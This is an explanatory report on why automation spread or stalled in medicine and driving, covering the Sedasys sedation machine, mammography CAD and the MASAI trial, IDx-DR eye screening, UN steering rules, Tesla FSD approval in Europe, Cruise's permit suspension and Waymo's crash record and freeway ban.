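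The rest of the gain had to come from treating more patients. Toledo expected to add two or three colonoscopies a day to the 15 it did in each room. Each extra one would have had to bring in $900 to $1,275 beyond its own costs to pay for using Sedasys on all of that day's patients. That amount would have been lower if the hospital had also cut a nursing shift in the recovery room, as it was considering.

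Loma Linda first used Sedasys for every eligible colonoscopy patient, then only for those who were hard to sedate with the usual drugs. Its head of gastroenterology, Michael Volk, blamed the set-up time and the cost of the disposable parts. He thought more hospitals might buy the machine if Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, separated the anaesthesia fee from the payment for the procedure. Lin and colleagues hoped instead for a single payment that included anaesthesia, which would let a practice keep whatever it saved on anaesthesia. Either change could have let the buyer keep part of the saving.

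### Why Johnson & Johnson gave up

Ethicon, the Johnson & Johnson division that sold Sedasys, announced in March 2016 that it was leaving the business and denied that safety was a reason. ICIJ's *Recall of Device Recall SEDASYS* shows that a recall in the FDA's most serious class began in May 2015. But Virginia Mason kept using the machine until late 2016 and reported no serious complications from the sedation in the machine's first year there.

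The company's cost-cutting helps explain the timing. BioWorld's *Rough start to 2016* (2016) reports that the company's medical device sales had fallen 2.9% in the first nine months of 2015, and that it planned to cut about 3,000 jobs in that business. But a company looking for savings is more likely to drop a product that sells badly, and cost-cutting does not explain why demand for Sedasys had, according to an insider, never met expectations.

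The effect of anaesthesiologists' resistance is harder to assess. *Case study*, from the US government's National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics, lists the society's opposition among the reasons for the lack of demand. The society may have contributed to the FDA's refusal, which delayed the machine by about three years, and to the conditions that followed, but the FDA based its stated reasons on the trial's results. Anaesthesiologists could not stop a hospital that wanted the machine. Toledo's head of surgical services overcame objections from his staff, and two members of Virginia Mason's anaesthesia department helped write the study of the machine's first year there.

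The narrow label reduced the market, though probably not enough to explain the failure. Noback called the limits on the machine's use very restrictive, and Goudra, Singh and Chandrasekhara (2014) warned in *SEDASYS®, airway, oxygenation, and ventilation* that endoscopies often need deep sedation, which Sedasys could not lawfully provide. But doctors at Virginia Mason completed 98.8% of colonoscopies and within four months were using seven machines for almost all low-risk outpatients, though the hospital sent sicker patients elsewhere. The label did not allow use without an anaesthesia professional, so fear of lawsuits may also have put off endoscopy centres that hoped to use the machine that way.

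Mahmoud and Mason (2018), in *Recent advances in intravenous anesthesia and anesthetics*, blame the machine's design. It could not deepen sedation by itself, and its dosing schedule was too slow for the rapid turnover of most upper endoscopies. A three-minute starting dose is a bigger delay in a short examination, and Virginia Mason's doctors also found upper endoscopies harder to do with Sedasys. The evidence on colonoscopies is mixed, since Loma Linda complained about the set-up time while Toledo expected to fit in more patients.

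The best-supported explanation for the withdrawal is that buyers did not gain from the machine. This explains why Loma Linda cut back on using it even though its doctors thought it improved safety, and why demand stayed weak after the FDA approved it. Andrew Ross, Virginia Mason's head of gastroenterology, said the company had told the hospital that its decision to withdraw the machine was purely economic. However, four hospitals are a small sample, and the machine was on sale for only about 18 months.

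The machine's history abroad suggests that American payment rules were not the only obstacle. Europe and Canada approved Sedasys in May 2010, three years before the United States. Yet Lin and colleagues wrote that nobody had used this kind of sedation in routine practice before their hospital did in 2014. Johnson & Johnson may have made little effort to sell it abroad, but there is no sign that hospitals there were eager to buy it.

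### The nurse with an ordinary pump

After Sedasys was withdrawn, Virginia Mason copied its dosing and safety rules, but had nurses control the propofol with the programmable pumps that hospitals already own. *Nurse-Administered Propofol Continuous Infusion Sedation* (Lin, La Selva and colleagues, 2021) compared 3,331 patients sedated this way with 3,603 earlier Sedasys patients. Recovery took 24.8 minutes, compared with 31.7 with the machine. Four patients briefly needed help breathing through a mask, compared with eight on Sedasys, and there were no serious complications from the sedation. The patients came from different years, so the comparison is weaker than a randomised trial, but it gives no sign that the automation improved safety or speed.

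This weakens Sedasys as an example of a profitable machine that other people stopped. Much of its value to an American hospital was legal, because it allowed a nurse to give propofol within the rules, whereas using an ordinary pump was off-label. A hospital willing to accept off-label use could get the same benefit more cheaply. The payment rules did block a large saving for insurers, but the saving came mainly from doing without the anaesthesia professional, which did not require Sedasys.

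In July 2021 the University of Colorado Hospital instead replaced nurses with anaesthesia staff in its endoscopy rooms, according to *Operational outcomes of propofol sedation versus fentanyl, midazolam and diphenhydramine sedation*. Typically one anaesthesiologist supervised three or four specialist nurses or assistants, whose only job was sedation. Anaesthesia staff raise the cost of an endoscopy by about 20%, according to *Predictors of Failed Conscious Sedation in Patients Undergoing an Outpatient Colonoscopy*, but the insurer pays much of the extra cost where these staff can bill for their own services.

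Anaesthesiologists in many other countries routinely use pumps that calculate how much drug has built up in the body and adjust the flow to hold a chosen concentration. Mahmoud and Mason report that millions of patients a year receive drugs this way, but that the method had not become routine in the United States. The pumps assist anaesthesiologists without replacing them. In 2015 researchers in Vancouver were testing a machine intended to automate anaesthesia fully, even for brain and heart surgery.

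The FDA has continued to prepare for machines that adjust drug doses by themselves. In 2022 the American Society of Anesthesiologists commented on the agency's draft guidance for these machines and suggested sorting them by risk, using factors such as sensor reliability (*ASA provides recommendations to FDA on physiologic closed-loop control draft guidance*, 2022). The FDA's records list both studies that could have loosened the conditions on Sedasys as terminated, and another company, Scott Laboratories, now holds the approval.

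Newer drugs may also reduce the need for such a machine. *Update on Sedation for Upper Gastrointestinal Endoscopy in Japan*, a 2026 review, describes a Japanese comparison in which patients given the sedative remimazolam were ready to leave or walk a median of 5 minutes after an upper endoscopy, compared with 39 minutes for those given midazolam.

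## Automated reading of medical images

American insurers paid hospitals nothing extra for using the Sedasys sedation machine, so hospitals had little reason to buy it. Medicare, by contrast, paid a fee each time software was used to search a mammogram, an X-ray image of the breast, for signs of cancer. Most of the country adopted the software before anyone had shown that it helped patients.

### A fee for computer-aided detection

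Computer-aided detection (CAD) software marks suspicious spots on an image. A radiologist, a doctor who specialises in reading medical images, then decides whether to investigate each mark. The FDA approved CAD for mammograms in 1998, after promising tests on selected sets of images. By 2001 radiologists used it on fewer than 5% of American screening mammograms, according to *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015). Medicare increased its payment for CAD in 2002, and by 2008 radiologists used it on 74% of Medicare patients' screening mammograms.

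In most of the earlier disputes, the yearly saving S in the adoption test came from wages. CAD saved no wages, because a radiologist still read every image and now had to check the software's marks, so S came from the extra fee for using it. At a hypothetical fee of $10 per mammogram, a centre that took 10,000 mammograms a year would have collected an extra $100,000 a year, even if the software never found an extra cancer. Over ten years at 8% interest, that income would have had a present value of about $670,000.

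NIH's *Computer-Aided Detection Reduces the Accuracy of Mammograms* (2007) summarises the first large study of CAD in everyday practice, led by Joshua Fenton of the University of California, Davis. His team examined 429,345 mammograms taken at 43 facilities in three states between 1998 and 2002. Seven of the facilities began using CAD during that time, so the team could compare their results before and after. Lehman and colleagues later compared digital mammograms from 2003 to 2009, of which 495,818 were read with CAD and 129,807 without it.

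In the table, sensitivity is the share of cancers that radiologists flagged, and specificity is the share of women without cancer whom they cleared.

| | 1998–2002, before CAD | 1998–2002, with CAD | 2003–2009, without CAD | 2003–2009, with CAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80.4% | 84.0% | 87.3% | 85.3% |
| Specificity | 90.2% | 87.2% | 91.4% | 91.6% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.15 | 4.20 | 4.1 | 4.1 |

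The rise in sensitivity in Fenton's study could easily be due to chance, unlike the fall in specificity. Radiologists using CAD recalled 32% more women for further tests, and 20% more women had a biopsy. Fenton's team estimated that for each extra woman diagnosed because of CAD, 156 women came back for tests they did not need and 14 had unnecessary biopsies.

The seven facilities had used CAD for only 18 months on average, so their radiologists may still have been learning to use it. Lehman and colleagues tested for a learning effect by leaving out each radiologist's first year with the software, and the results did not change. In the same study, the 107 radiologists who worked both with and without CAD caught 83.3% of cancers with it and 89.6% without it. That comparison is less secure because they read only 45,990 mammograms without CAD, which would include about 230 cancers at the study's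 average rate. An earlier experiment offers a possible explanation for the lower rate with CAD, as radiologists were less likely to act on some visible abnormalities when the software had not marked them.

Computer-aided detection (CAD) did well on test sets partly because those sets contained many cancers, while in breast screening only about five women in 1,000 have cancer. Lehman and colleagues calculated that, even under the most optimistic assumptions, CAD would find one extra cancer per 1,000 women while making 2,000 to 4,000 false marks. Radiologists would have to dismiss an average of two to four false marks per woman and still notice the mark on the extra cancer.

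CAD cost the United States more than $400 million a year. The ASCO Post reports that in a study of Medicare's share, $163 million of the $279 million total went to CAD fees. The rest paid for follow-up procedures and for treating ductal carcinoma in situ (abnormal cells confined to the milk ducts), which in many cases might never have caused harm.

Medicare's separate fee for computer-aided detection (CAD) in mammography ended in January 2017. AuntMinnie's *CMS releases 2017 Medicare Physician Fee Schedule* reports that new billing codes combined mammography with CAD and that the old CAD codes disappeared. Aubry and Verhovshek's *CPT 2017 Updates Mammography Codes, but CMS Does Not* (2017) explains that radiology practices then used the same Medicare code whether or not they had used CAD. Two critics of CAD, Joann Elmore and Christoph Lee, date the end of payment to 2018, according to UCLA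 Health's *Jonsson Comprehensive Cancer Center researcher urges caution on AI in mammography*. Medicare changed its code numbers that year, but the codes it replaced already included CAD.

*Utilization of Computer-Aided Detection for Digital Screening Mammography in the United States* (2018) reports three national surveys, which found that 91% of digital mammography facilities used CAD in 2008, 90% in 2011 and 92% in March 2016. Nine years of unfavourable research had not reduced its use while the fee lasted. The last survey came nine months before the fee ended, so it cannot show whether facilities then dropped CAD. They had little reason to drop it, since they had already bought the software and could keep running it cheaply.

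### Software that advises and software that decides

Newer systems learn from large collections of images and usually give each new image a score for how likely it is to show disease. *Transforming Breast Imaging*, a 2025 review, describes an analysis in which such software, working alone, read mammograms at least as well as radiologists. The software found more cancers but also raised more false alarms, and the review notes that results varied between groups of patients.

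Most approved software advises a doctor, who makes the decision. *A reimbursement framework for artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Abràmoff, Roehrenbeck and colleagues, 2022) calls a system autonomous if it makes a clinical decision without human oversight. The same program could work either way, but the choice affects whom the insurer pays and whom the patient can sue.

US regulators have approved more than 1,200 AI medical devices since 2016, about 81% of them for radiology, according to AuntMinnie's *Medicare pays about one-third of radiology SaaS AI claims*. Few of them earn a separate fee. *AI Software Among Commercially Insured Populations* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) searched the insurance claims of 16 million American adults for AI services with their own billing codes. Use rose from 335 services in 2018 to 6,939 in 2023, but only 8,272 patients had received one. Three-quarters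 of the services were a single test that estimates blood flow in the heart's arteries from a scan. These counts leave out software that hospitals use without billing for it, so they probably understate total use by a wide margin.

### The Swedish screening trial

Sweden invites women aged 40 to 74 to regular mammograms, and two radiologists normally read each one, so software could take over one of the two readings. American centres usually have one reader, so computer-aided detection (CAD) added to that radiologist's work.

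The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to standard reading or AI-supported reading between April 2021 and December 2022. In the AI-supported group, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read the mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*.

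Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that AI-supported screening found 29% more cancers and reduced radiologists' reading workload by 44%. Giving every woman one reader instead of two would have reduced the workload by 50%, so the result implies that about one woman in eight still had two readers.

Finding more cancers does not prove that a test is better, as CAD's extra cases of ductal carcinoma in situ showed. A stricter measure is the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear result and before the next screening. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

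| MASAI result | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The 12% drop in interval cancers, which news reports emphasised, is well within chance. The true effect could lie between a 35% drop and an 18% rise. The researchers had set out to show that AI support would not raise the rate by more than 20%, and they narrowly succeeded. The better evidence for the software is that sensitivity rose without more false alarms, and that most of the extra cancers detected were small invasive ones, which can spread.

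The trial supports replacing the second reader, but it did not test the software without a radiologist. Kristina Lång, who led it, says that many Swedish regions have begun using AI in screening, and that the main task is connecting the software to existing computer systems. The regions fund the screening, so the body that pays for the software generally also gains the radiologists' time. Sweden is short of breast radiologists, so the saved hours are unlikely to leave any of them without work.

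An American centre with one reader per mammogram would save little labour by copying the Swedish method, but it could still find more cancers. In February 2026 the cardiologist Eric Topol argued in *Why All Mammograms Should Incorporate A.I* that radiologists should use AI on every mammogram. Elmore replied that adopting AI without rigorous evaluation risked repeating the mistakes of CAD. According to AuntMinnie's *What lessons can be learned from mammography CAD?*, she and Lee had proposed in 2022 that insurers pay for new AI tools only while developers gather evidence on patients' outcomes. MASAI has supplied much of that evidence, but for a screening system with two readers.

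### An eye test without a doctor

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina and cause blindness, but doctors can largely prevent the blindness if they find the damage early. Fewer than two-thirds of Americans with diabetes have the recommended yearly eye examination, according to the Association of Optometrists' *Slow uptake of AI systems for identification of diabetic eye disease* (2024).

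On 11 April 2018 the FDA announced that it had authorised IDx-DR, a program that examines photographs of the retina. It was the first device the agency had authorised to give a screening decision without a clinician also interpreting the image, according to Reuters' *U.S. FDA approves AI device to detect diabetic eye disease* (2018). Staff at an ordinary clinic take the photographs with a particular model of camera. The program then either refers the patient to an eye specialist or recommends another test in 12 months, as described in the American College of Physicians' *First AI device approved to detect diabetes-related eye problems* (2018).

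Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* reports that the program had a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7% in the 900-patient trial behind the authorisation. If 1,000 people took the test and 200 had the disease, the program would refer about 174 of those 200, miss about 26, and wrongly refer about 74 healthy people. Specialists would see about 250 people instead of 1,000.

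IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, faced fewer obstacles than most medical AI. The American Medical Association holds that makers of autonomous AI should accept liability for its performance, and IDx-DR's manufacturer does so by contract. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, a 2026 review, calls this arrangement exceptional. The test received its own billing code, 92229, in January 2021, and Medicare set a national payment for it.

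Uptake of AI screening for diabetic eye disease was still tiny. Medical Dialogues' *AI imaging helps enhance early diabetic retinopathy detection and improve patient outcomes* (2024) describes a study of nearly 5 million American patients with diabetes at 62 healthcare organisations, in which only 4.2% had any imaging for the disease. Clinics billed the code for AI screening 3,440 times from 2021 to 2023, according to Eyes On Eyecare (2025). That is about three tests a day across the whole database, and 2.2% of the imaging visits. The manufacturer reports that more than 1,000 clinics have the system, so many of them may use it rarely.

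The size of the payment probably affects which clinics buy the system. Medicare pays about $40 a test. Suppose the software charge and staff time take $30 of that. A clinic that tests 500 patients a year would keep $5,000 a year. Ten years of that income, discounted at 8%, is worth about $33,500 today, which might cover the camera and installation. A clinic that tests 100 would keep $1,000 a year, worth about $6,700 today, and probably would not buy the system.

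Abràmoff and colleagues propose a way to set such payments. If a specialist's examination costs v and a fraction c of patients have one, the insurer spends an average of v × c per patient. It could therefore pay v × c for an AI test, test everybody and spend the same total. If an examination costs $100 and 60% of patients have one, the payment would be $60. But this leaves out the cost of referrals. If a quarter of those tested then need the $100 examination, the insurer spends $85 per patient, about 40% more than before, although more patients would get care. Abràmoff's company makes IDx-DR, and he and his colleagues acknowledge in the paper that he may be biased in favour of payment for AI.

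The test also seems to complement eye specialists more than it replaces them. *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases real-world specialist clinic productivity in a cluster-randomized trial* found that specialists' clinics became more productive when they used it. Because most patients in the American database had no eye imaging, many AI tests would add to specialists' work by sending them patients they would not otherwise have seen.

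### What keeps a person reading

In the United States, federal quality standards require a qualified physician to interpret every mammogram. For other images, the labour a device can save depends largely on what the FDA has authorised it to do, as with Sedasys. Software approved as an aid, for example, cannot simply take over the reading.

Payment rules also favour software that advises a radiologist over software that reads images alone. Medicare's physician fees have separate parts for the doctor's work, practice expenses and liability insurance, and Abràmoff and colleagues explain that the cost of AI belongs under practice expenses. If software read an image alone, the practice would have no doctor's work to bill for, but a radiologist who reads faster with AI help can read more scans and collect more fees.

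Hospitals have received only limited payments for using AI. Medicare has paid them extra for using a program that detects strokes on scans, but such payments last three years, cover at most 65% of the technology's cost and apply only when treating the patient costs the hospital more than Medicare's fixed payment.

Malpractice law puts a different pressure on radiologists, because one who overrules the software leaves a record of the disagreement. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes how Brown's Michael Bernstein and his colleagues gave more than 1,300 members of the public two invented lawsuits to test how jurors might judge such cases. In one, a radiologist had missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. The researchers varied whether AI had been used, whether it had found the bleeding, and whether participants learned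 its error rates.

Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports a second experiment, published in March 2026, with 282 participants. In both versions, the AI found bleeding that the radiologist missed. The radiologist read the scan only after the AI's warning in one version, and both before and after it in the other.

| What participants read about the missed bleeding | Share against the radiologist |
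|---|---|
| 2025: no AI mentioned | 56% |
| 2025: AI missed it too | 50% |
| 2025: AI missed it too, and participants learned how often it misses | 33% |
| 2025: AI found it | nearly 75% |
| 2026: AI found it, radiologist read the scan once | nearly 75% |
| 2026: AI found it, radiologist read the scan twice | 53% |

The legally safer routine requires two readings, which would cancel any time the software saves. Agreeing with the software is the easier way to avoid blame, but Grayson Baird, who worked on both studies, warns that patients would then undergo and pay for extra tests.

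Despite this result, AI could lower a radiologist's total legal risk. In a hypothetical example, a radiologist working without AI misses 100 bleeds, and patients sue and win in 56 of those cases. If AI finds 60 of the 100 and the radiologist accepts 40 of its warnings, 60 misses remain. At the jurors' rates, patients would win about 15 of the 20 cases in which the radiologist overruled the AI and 20 of the 40 that both missed, or 35 in all. Liability can therefore encourage hospitals to use AI while discouraging radiologists from overruling it.

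The experiments are limited because participants read a short description on their own, without lawyers, expert witnesses or other jurors, and real malpractice cases usually settle before trial. Neither experiment tested whom participants would blame if software had read the scan alone. The law keeps a person involved mainly because most makers of advisory software leave responsibility with the doctor. A maker that wanted to remove the doctor would have to accept that liability, as the maker of IDx-DR does, and recover the cost through the price of each test.

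### The prediction of 2016

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks used in today's systems, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because software would do better within five years, or perhaps ten. He was largely right about accuracy in some tasks, including reading mammograms, but wrong to infer that radiologists would no longer be needed. Ten years later, Swedish hospitals still cannot find enough breast radiologists, even though the MASAI trial showed how to save almost half of their reading time.

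American payment and liability rules only partly explain why software hasn't replaced radiologists. Sweden has neither Medicare's fee schedule nor American malpractice juries, yet its hospitals kept one radiologist on every mammogram. The FDA, Medicare and the manufacturer had removed most of the legal obstacles to software doing the eye test alone, but clinics hardly used it. Payment rules have strongly affected how fast medical software such as CAD spreads, but there is less evidence that they alone keep radiologists employed.

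Doubt about accuracy in new settings explains more of the delay. Computer-aided detection (CAD) performed well on selected images but disappointed in ordinary clinics, and it took years and large studies to establish this. Today's software is much better, but a hospital cannot assume that results from Swedish women or from one model of camera will hold for its own patients and equipment. Each autonomous use needs its own evidence, and IDx-DR's trial covered only diabetic retinopathy.

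Radiologists also do work that a reading program doesn't. After a suspicious mammogram, somebody has to order and interpret further images, take a biopsy and explain the findings to the patient. Better detection can increase this work. MASAI found 29% more cancers, and each needed follow-up.

Unmet demand probably matters at least as much. If screening programmes are short of readers and many people with diabetes never have their eyes examined, cheaper reading is first used to reduce the backlog. It would cut jobs only once the extra images no longer filled the time saved, and this would happen later in a hospital that still needs a physician to sign off each image.

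## Driverless cars and trucks

Taxis and lorries need paid drivers, so driverless vehicles could save a great deal of labour. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from a safety institute funded by American insurers, explains the usual scale of automation. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment. A Level 3 car drives itself in limited conditions, but the person in the driver's seat must take over when asked. A Level 4 car, such as the robotaxis run by Alphabet's subsidiary Waymo, needs nobody at the wheel within the conditions it was designed for.

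In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own cars meet federal safety standards, none of which covers automated driving. The federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), mostly acts after cars are on sale, through recalls. States decide what may drive on their roads, and some issue permits for driverless vehicles. In Europe, Japan and many other countries, a government authority must approve each type of vehicle before anyone can sell it, largely under regulations that countries write together at the United Nations. An American carmaker can therefore sell a function that no rule forbids, while a European one generally has to wait for a rule that allows it. The burden of proof differed in much the same way between the American and European inquiries into airliner crews.

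### Automatic steering at ten kilometres an hour

The version of UN Regulation 79, on steering equipment, in force from April 2005 let a car steer itself continuously only at up to 10 km/h, enough for parking (UNECE, *Regulation No 79*, 2008). The function had to switch off if the car exceeded that speed by more than 20%. At higher speeds the car could only make brief corrections, such as steering back into its lane.

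Like California's tractor rule, the limit barely affected manufacturers until they had a machine that it prohibited. By the mid-2010s, several companies could make a car follow a motorway lane. The UN then formed a working group to consider higher speeds, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automatically Commanded Steering Functions (ACSF)*, and countries relaxed the rules in stages.

| From | Rule | What a car could newly do | Main conditions |
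|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Regulation 79 | Steer itself while parking | Up to 10 km/h |
| By October 2018 | Regulation 79, amended | Follow its lane at motorway speed, and change lanes on the driver's command | Hands on the wheel |
| January 2021 | Regulation 157 | Drive itself in one lane (Level 3) | Motorway-type roads, up to 60 km/h |
| January 2023 | Regulation 157, amended | Drive itself and change lanes | Up to 130 km/h |
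| September 2024 | Regulation 171 | Carry out more manoeuvres under the driver's supervision | Driver must stay attentive |

*UN Regulation No. 79* (2018) required a car that was keeping itself in its lane to show a warning if the driver let go of the wheel for 15 seconds and to sound an alarm after 30. If the driver still did not respond, the lane-keeping function had to switch off within another 30 seconds. Cars could change lanes automatically only on divided roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists. The regulation also defined three more advanced functions, including one that would keep choosing and making lane changes on its own, but left them out of its scope until countries agreed on requirements.

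A limit on cornering altered vehicles already on sale. Automated steering could not produce a sideways acceleration of more than 3 metres per second squared, so on a bend with a radius of 100 metres, a driver who wanted to go faster than about 62 km/h had to steer. In 2019 Tesla reduced how sharply its cars in Europe would steer themselves and changed how they moved between lanes.

UN Regulation 157 let carmakers sell Level 3 systems, but few did. IIHS calls such vehicles very rare. The UN rules cannot be the main reason for this, because they do not apply in the United States, where Level 3 is also rare. The California State Assembly found only one company with a permit to deploy a Level 3 car in the state.

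Carmakers have little scope to avoid Regulation 79, because the countries that apply it recognise one another's approvals and a carmaker that ignored it would lose dozens of markets at once. Some countries also accept it in place of their own rules. For example, *Australian Design Rule 90/00* (Department of Infrastructure, Regional Development and Cities, 2018) treats its technical requirements as equivalent to Australia's.

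### Tesla's European software

Tesla's "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" steers, turns and changes lanes on city streets as well as motorways. It is a Level 2 system, so the driver remains responsible. Tesla opened it to all its North American buyers in November 2022. Europeans waited more than three years, until the Netherlands approved it under a procedure for new technology that existing rules do not cover. Other countries can recognise such an approval, and a committee of EU member states can extend it to the whole Union.

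The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety group, objects to this route. Its *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026) warned in April that a committee that meets in private could allow hands-off driving in cities and on rural roads across the EU based on one country's approval. The committee may vote on 15 December, according to ETSC's *Q&A* (2026).

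Governments have used the wait for approval to bargain. In October 2026, Germany's transport ministry announced that it had settled technical and liability questions with Tesla and would support EU approval of FSD (Nedelea, *Tesla FSD Just Got The Green Light From Germany*). Tesla offered to rename the product "Tesla Assisted Driving" to make clear that drivers are still fully responsible. FSD was available in eight European countries at the time.

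Afonso (2026), in *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*, reports that the Dutch authority approved Tesla's request to reduce how much its software can exceed the speed limit. On a 50 km/h street, the system's top speed falls from 75 km/h to 55.

The rules caused only part of the delay, since Tesla also had to adapt its software to European signs and roads. But the approval system clearly redirected the product, and Tesla sells a faster version where no authority has to approve it first.

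### Cruise and the missing part of the video

General Motors (GM) bought Cruise, a San Francisco robotaxi developer, in 2016. In California, a robotaxi company needs permits from both the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless vehicles, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses companies to carry passengers. The DMV issues a permit once it is satisfied that the vehicles pose no unreasonable risk in the conditions they are designed for (CPUC, 2026). The company must apply again before it expands the area where it operates.

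In August 2023 the CPUC let Cruise and Waymo charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. On 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact and did not detect that she was underneath, so the car tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

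Cruise's staff met regulators the next day and did not tell them about the dragging. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm hired by Cruise, reported in January 2024 that more than 100 employees had known about it before those meetings. The staff had planned to play the video instead of describing the dragging, but a poor internet connection may have kept some officials from seeing all of it. The lawyers blamed bad judgement and a hostile attitude to regulators, and did not find that the company's leaders had set out to deceive. The DMV maintained that Cruise had shown it only the part of the video up to the car's first stop.

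On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits to deploy its driverless cars for public use and to test them without a driver. Its main reasons were that the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented their safety. Two days later Cruise halted its driverless service everywhere, including states where the DMV had no authority. It recalled 950 cars in November to correct their software, and its chief executive resigned.

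Cruise's official penalties were small, totaling about $2.1 million. It paid $112,500 to the CPUC, $1.5 million to NHTSA, and $500,000 in a criminal case in which it admitted filing a false report with NHTSA. Its settlement with the pedestrian was reportedly around $10 million. GM lost about $3.5 billion on Cruise in 2023. In December 2024 it stopped funding the robotaxi business, after spending more than $10 billion on it since 2016.

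GM blamed the time and money it would take to expand, and growing competition. The lost permits contributed to both. In an invented example, a robotaxi programme spends $2 billion a year and expects to be worth $20 billion once it can expand. At 8% interest, a one-year delay reduces that value by about $1.5 billion and adds $2 billion in spending, for a total loss of $3.5 billion. A suspension can therefore hurt a firm with a large engineering team far more than a fine would.

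The suspension may not have been decisive. Ford and Volkswagen shut down Argo AI, their driverless-car company, in October 2022, although no regulator forced them to. Cruise's safety record is also hard to judge. IIHS identified 50 crashes involving its vehicles between 2021 and 2024 that a person would probably have reported to the police, but outsiders cannot calculate a crash rate because Cruise did not publish its mileage.

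### Waymo under the same regulators

Waymo held the same kinds of permits as Cruise in the same city and kept them. Its paid rides grew from about 50,000 a week in May 2024 to 150,000 that October, while Cruise was still suspended. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports that Waymo was providing more than half a million a week by November 2026. A year earlier, CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* reported that the DMV had enlarged the area where Waymo may operate.

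Waymo publishes its crashes and mileage, and reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. It used police records from the same cities to estimate how many crashes human drivers would have had over that distance. By that estimate, its cars had 82% fewer crashes with an injury and 95% fewer with a serious injury or death. IIHS made its own comparison, covering about 50 million miles up to 2024 and all crashes serious enough for a police report.

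| Waymo's crash rate compared with human drivers | Waymo: any injury, to June 2026 | IIHS: police-reportable, 2021–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| All areas | 82% lower | 68% lower |
| Phoenix | 71% lower | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 90% lower | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 65% lower | 71% lower |
| Austin | 84% lower | 4% higher |

The columns measure different things, and IIHS had data on few miles in Austin. For injury crashes alone, IIHS found a reduction of 81%, almost the same as Waymo's figure. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) points out that driverless cars often travel empty, so fewer people are exposed to injury. That cannot explain why Waymo's cars had 7 crashes that injured a pedestrian, compared with about 93 expected of human drivers.

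Neither comparison covers freeways, which account for 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes and are where Waymo ran into trouble. In May 2026 its cars drove into active construction zones. The DMV imposed restrictions, and in June Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis to correct the fault. In November three more cars entered a closed work area on Highway 101, and another tried to get past highway patrol officers who were slowing traffic. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports no injuries or crashes near the Highway 101 site.

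California's DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways starting 11 November. KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety': California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations* (2026) reports that the order stands until the company shows it has corrected the problem. Waymo can still drive on city streets. Because the DMV can restrict a permit for one type of road while the rest of the business continues, it has a reason to act before anyone is hurt.

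The order's effects went beyond California. Waymo had offered freeway rides in five areas, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). It stopped them all, its second freeway pause of the year (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The same software drives every car, so a fault that shows up in one state is a reason to stop in every state. By 30 November Waymo had also issued two more recalls, one of which had no fix yet (Carscoops, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

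California gained more ways to intervene in April 2026. Sierra Daily News reports that emergency officials can declare temporary zones that driverless cars must leave or stay out of. The state may restrict or suspend the permit of a company whose cars ignore such a zone. The state's new rules also require more data from companies, but IIHS notes that federal rules do not require them to report mileage. A company can therefore avoid a comparison like the one Waymo has invited.

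### Who pays after a crash

When a human driver causes a crash, injured people usually claim from the driver's insurer, which pays no more than the policy's limit. If nobody was driving, an injured person in the United States can sue the company operating the car for negligence or the car's manufacturer for selling a defective product. Waymo developed its driving system and runs its fleet, so it has few other companies to share liability with.

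This can make even a safe machine expensive. Suppose a serious injury costs $2 million and a typical driver has $100,000 of cover and few assets. A large company would pay the full $2 million, 20 times as much as the driver, so its cars would have to cause 95% fewer such crashes for it to pay the same total. Waymo reports a 95% reduction in serious injuries, although its count includes crashes that other people caused.

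Claims data are a better guide to what a company will owe because they depend on who was at fault. In 2024 Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re examined 25.3 million driverless miles and found 92% fewer bodily injury claims than for human drivers. Waymo took part in the study, but Swiss Re's business is pricing such risks.

Keeping a driver in charge shifts most, but not all, of the liability away from the carmaker. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla one-third responsible for a fatal 2019 crash in which a driver using its Autopilot system had looked down for a dropped phone. The jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. Still, the driver's insurer pays for most Level 2 crashes. A carmaker that sold Level 3 would take on responsibility while the car drives itself, in cars that it neither owns nor maintains. Liability is therefore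 a plausible reason manufacturers have preferred systems that a driver must supervise.

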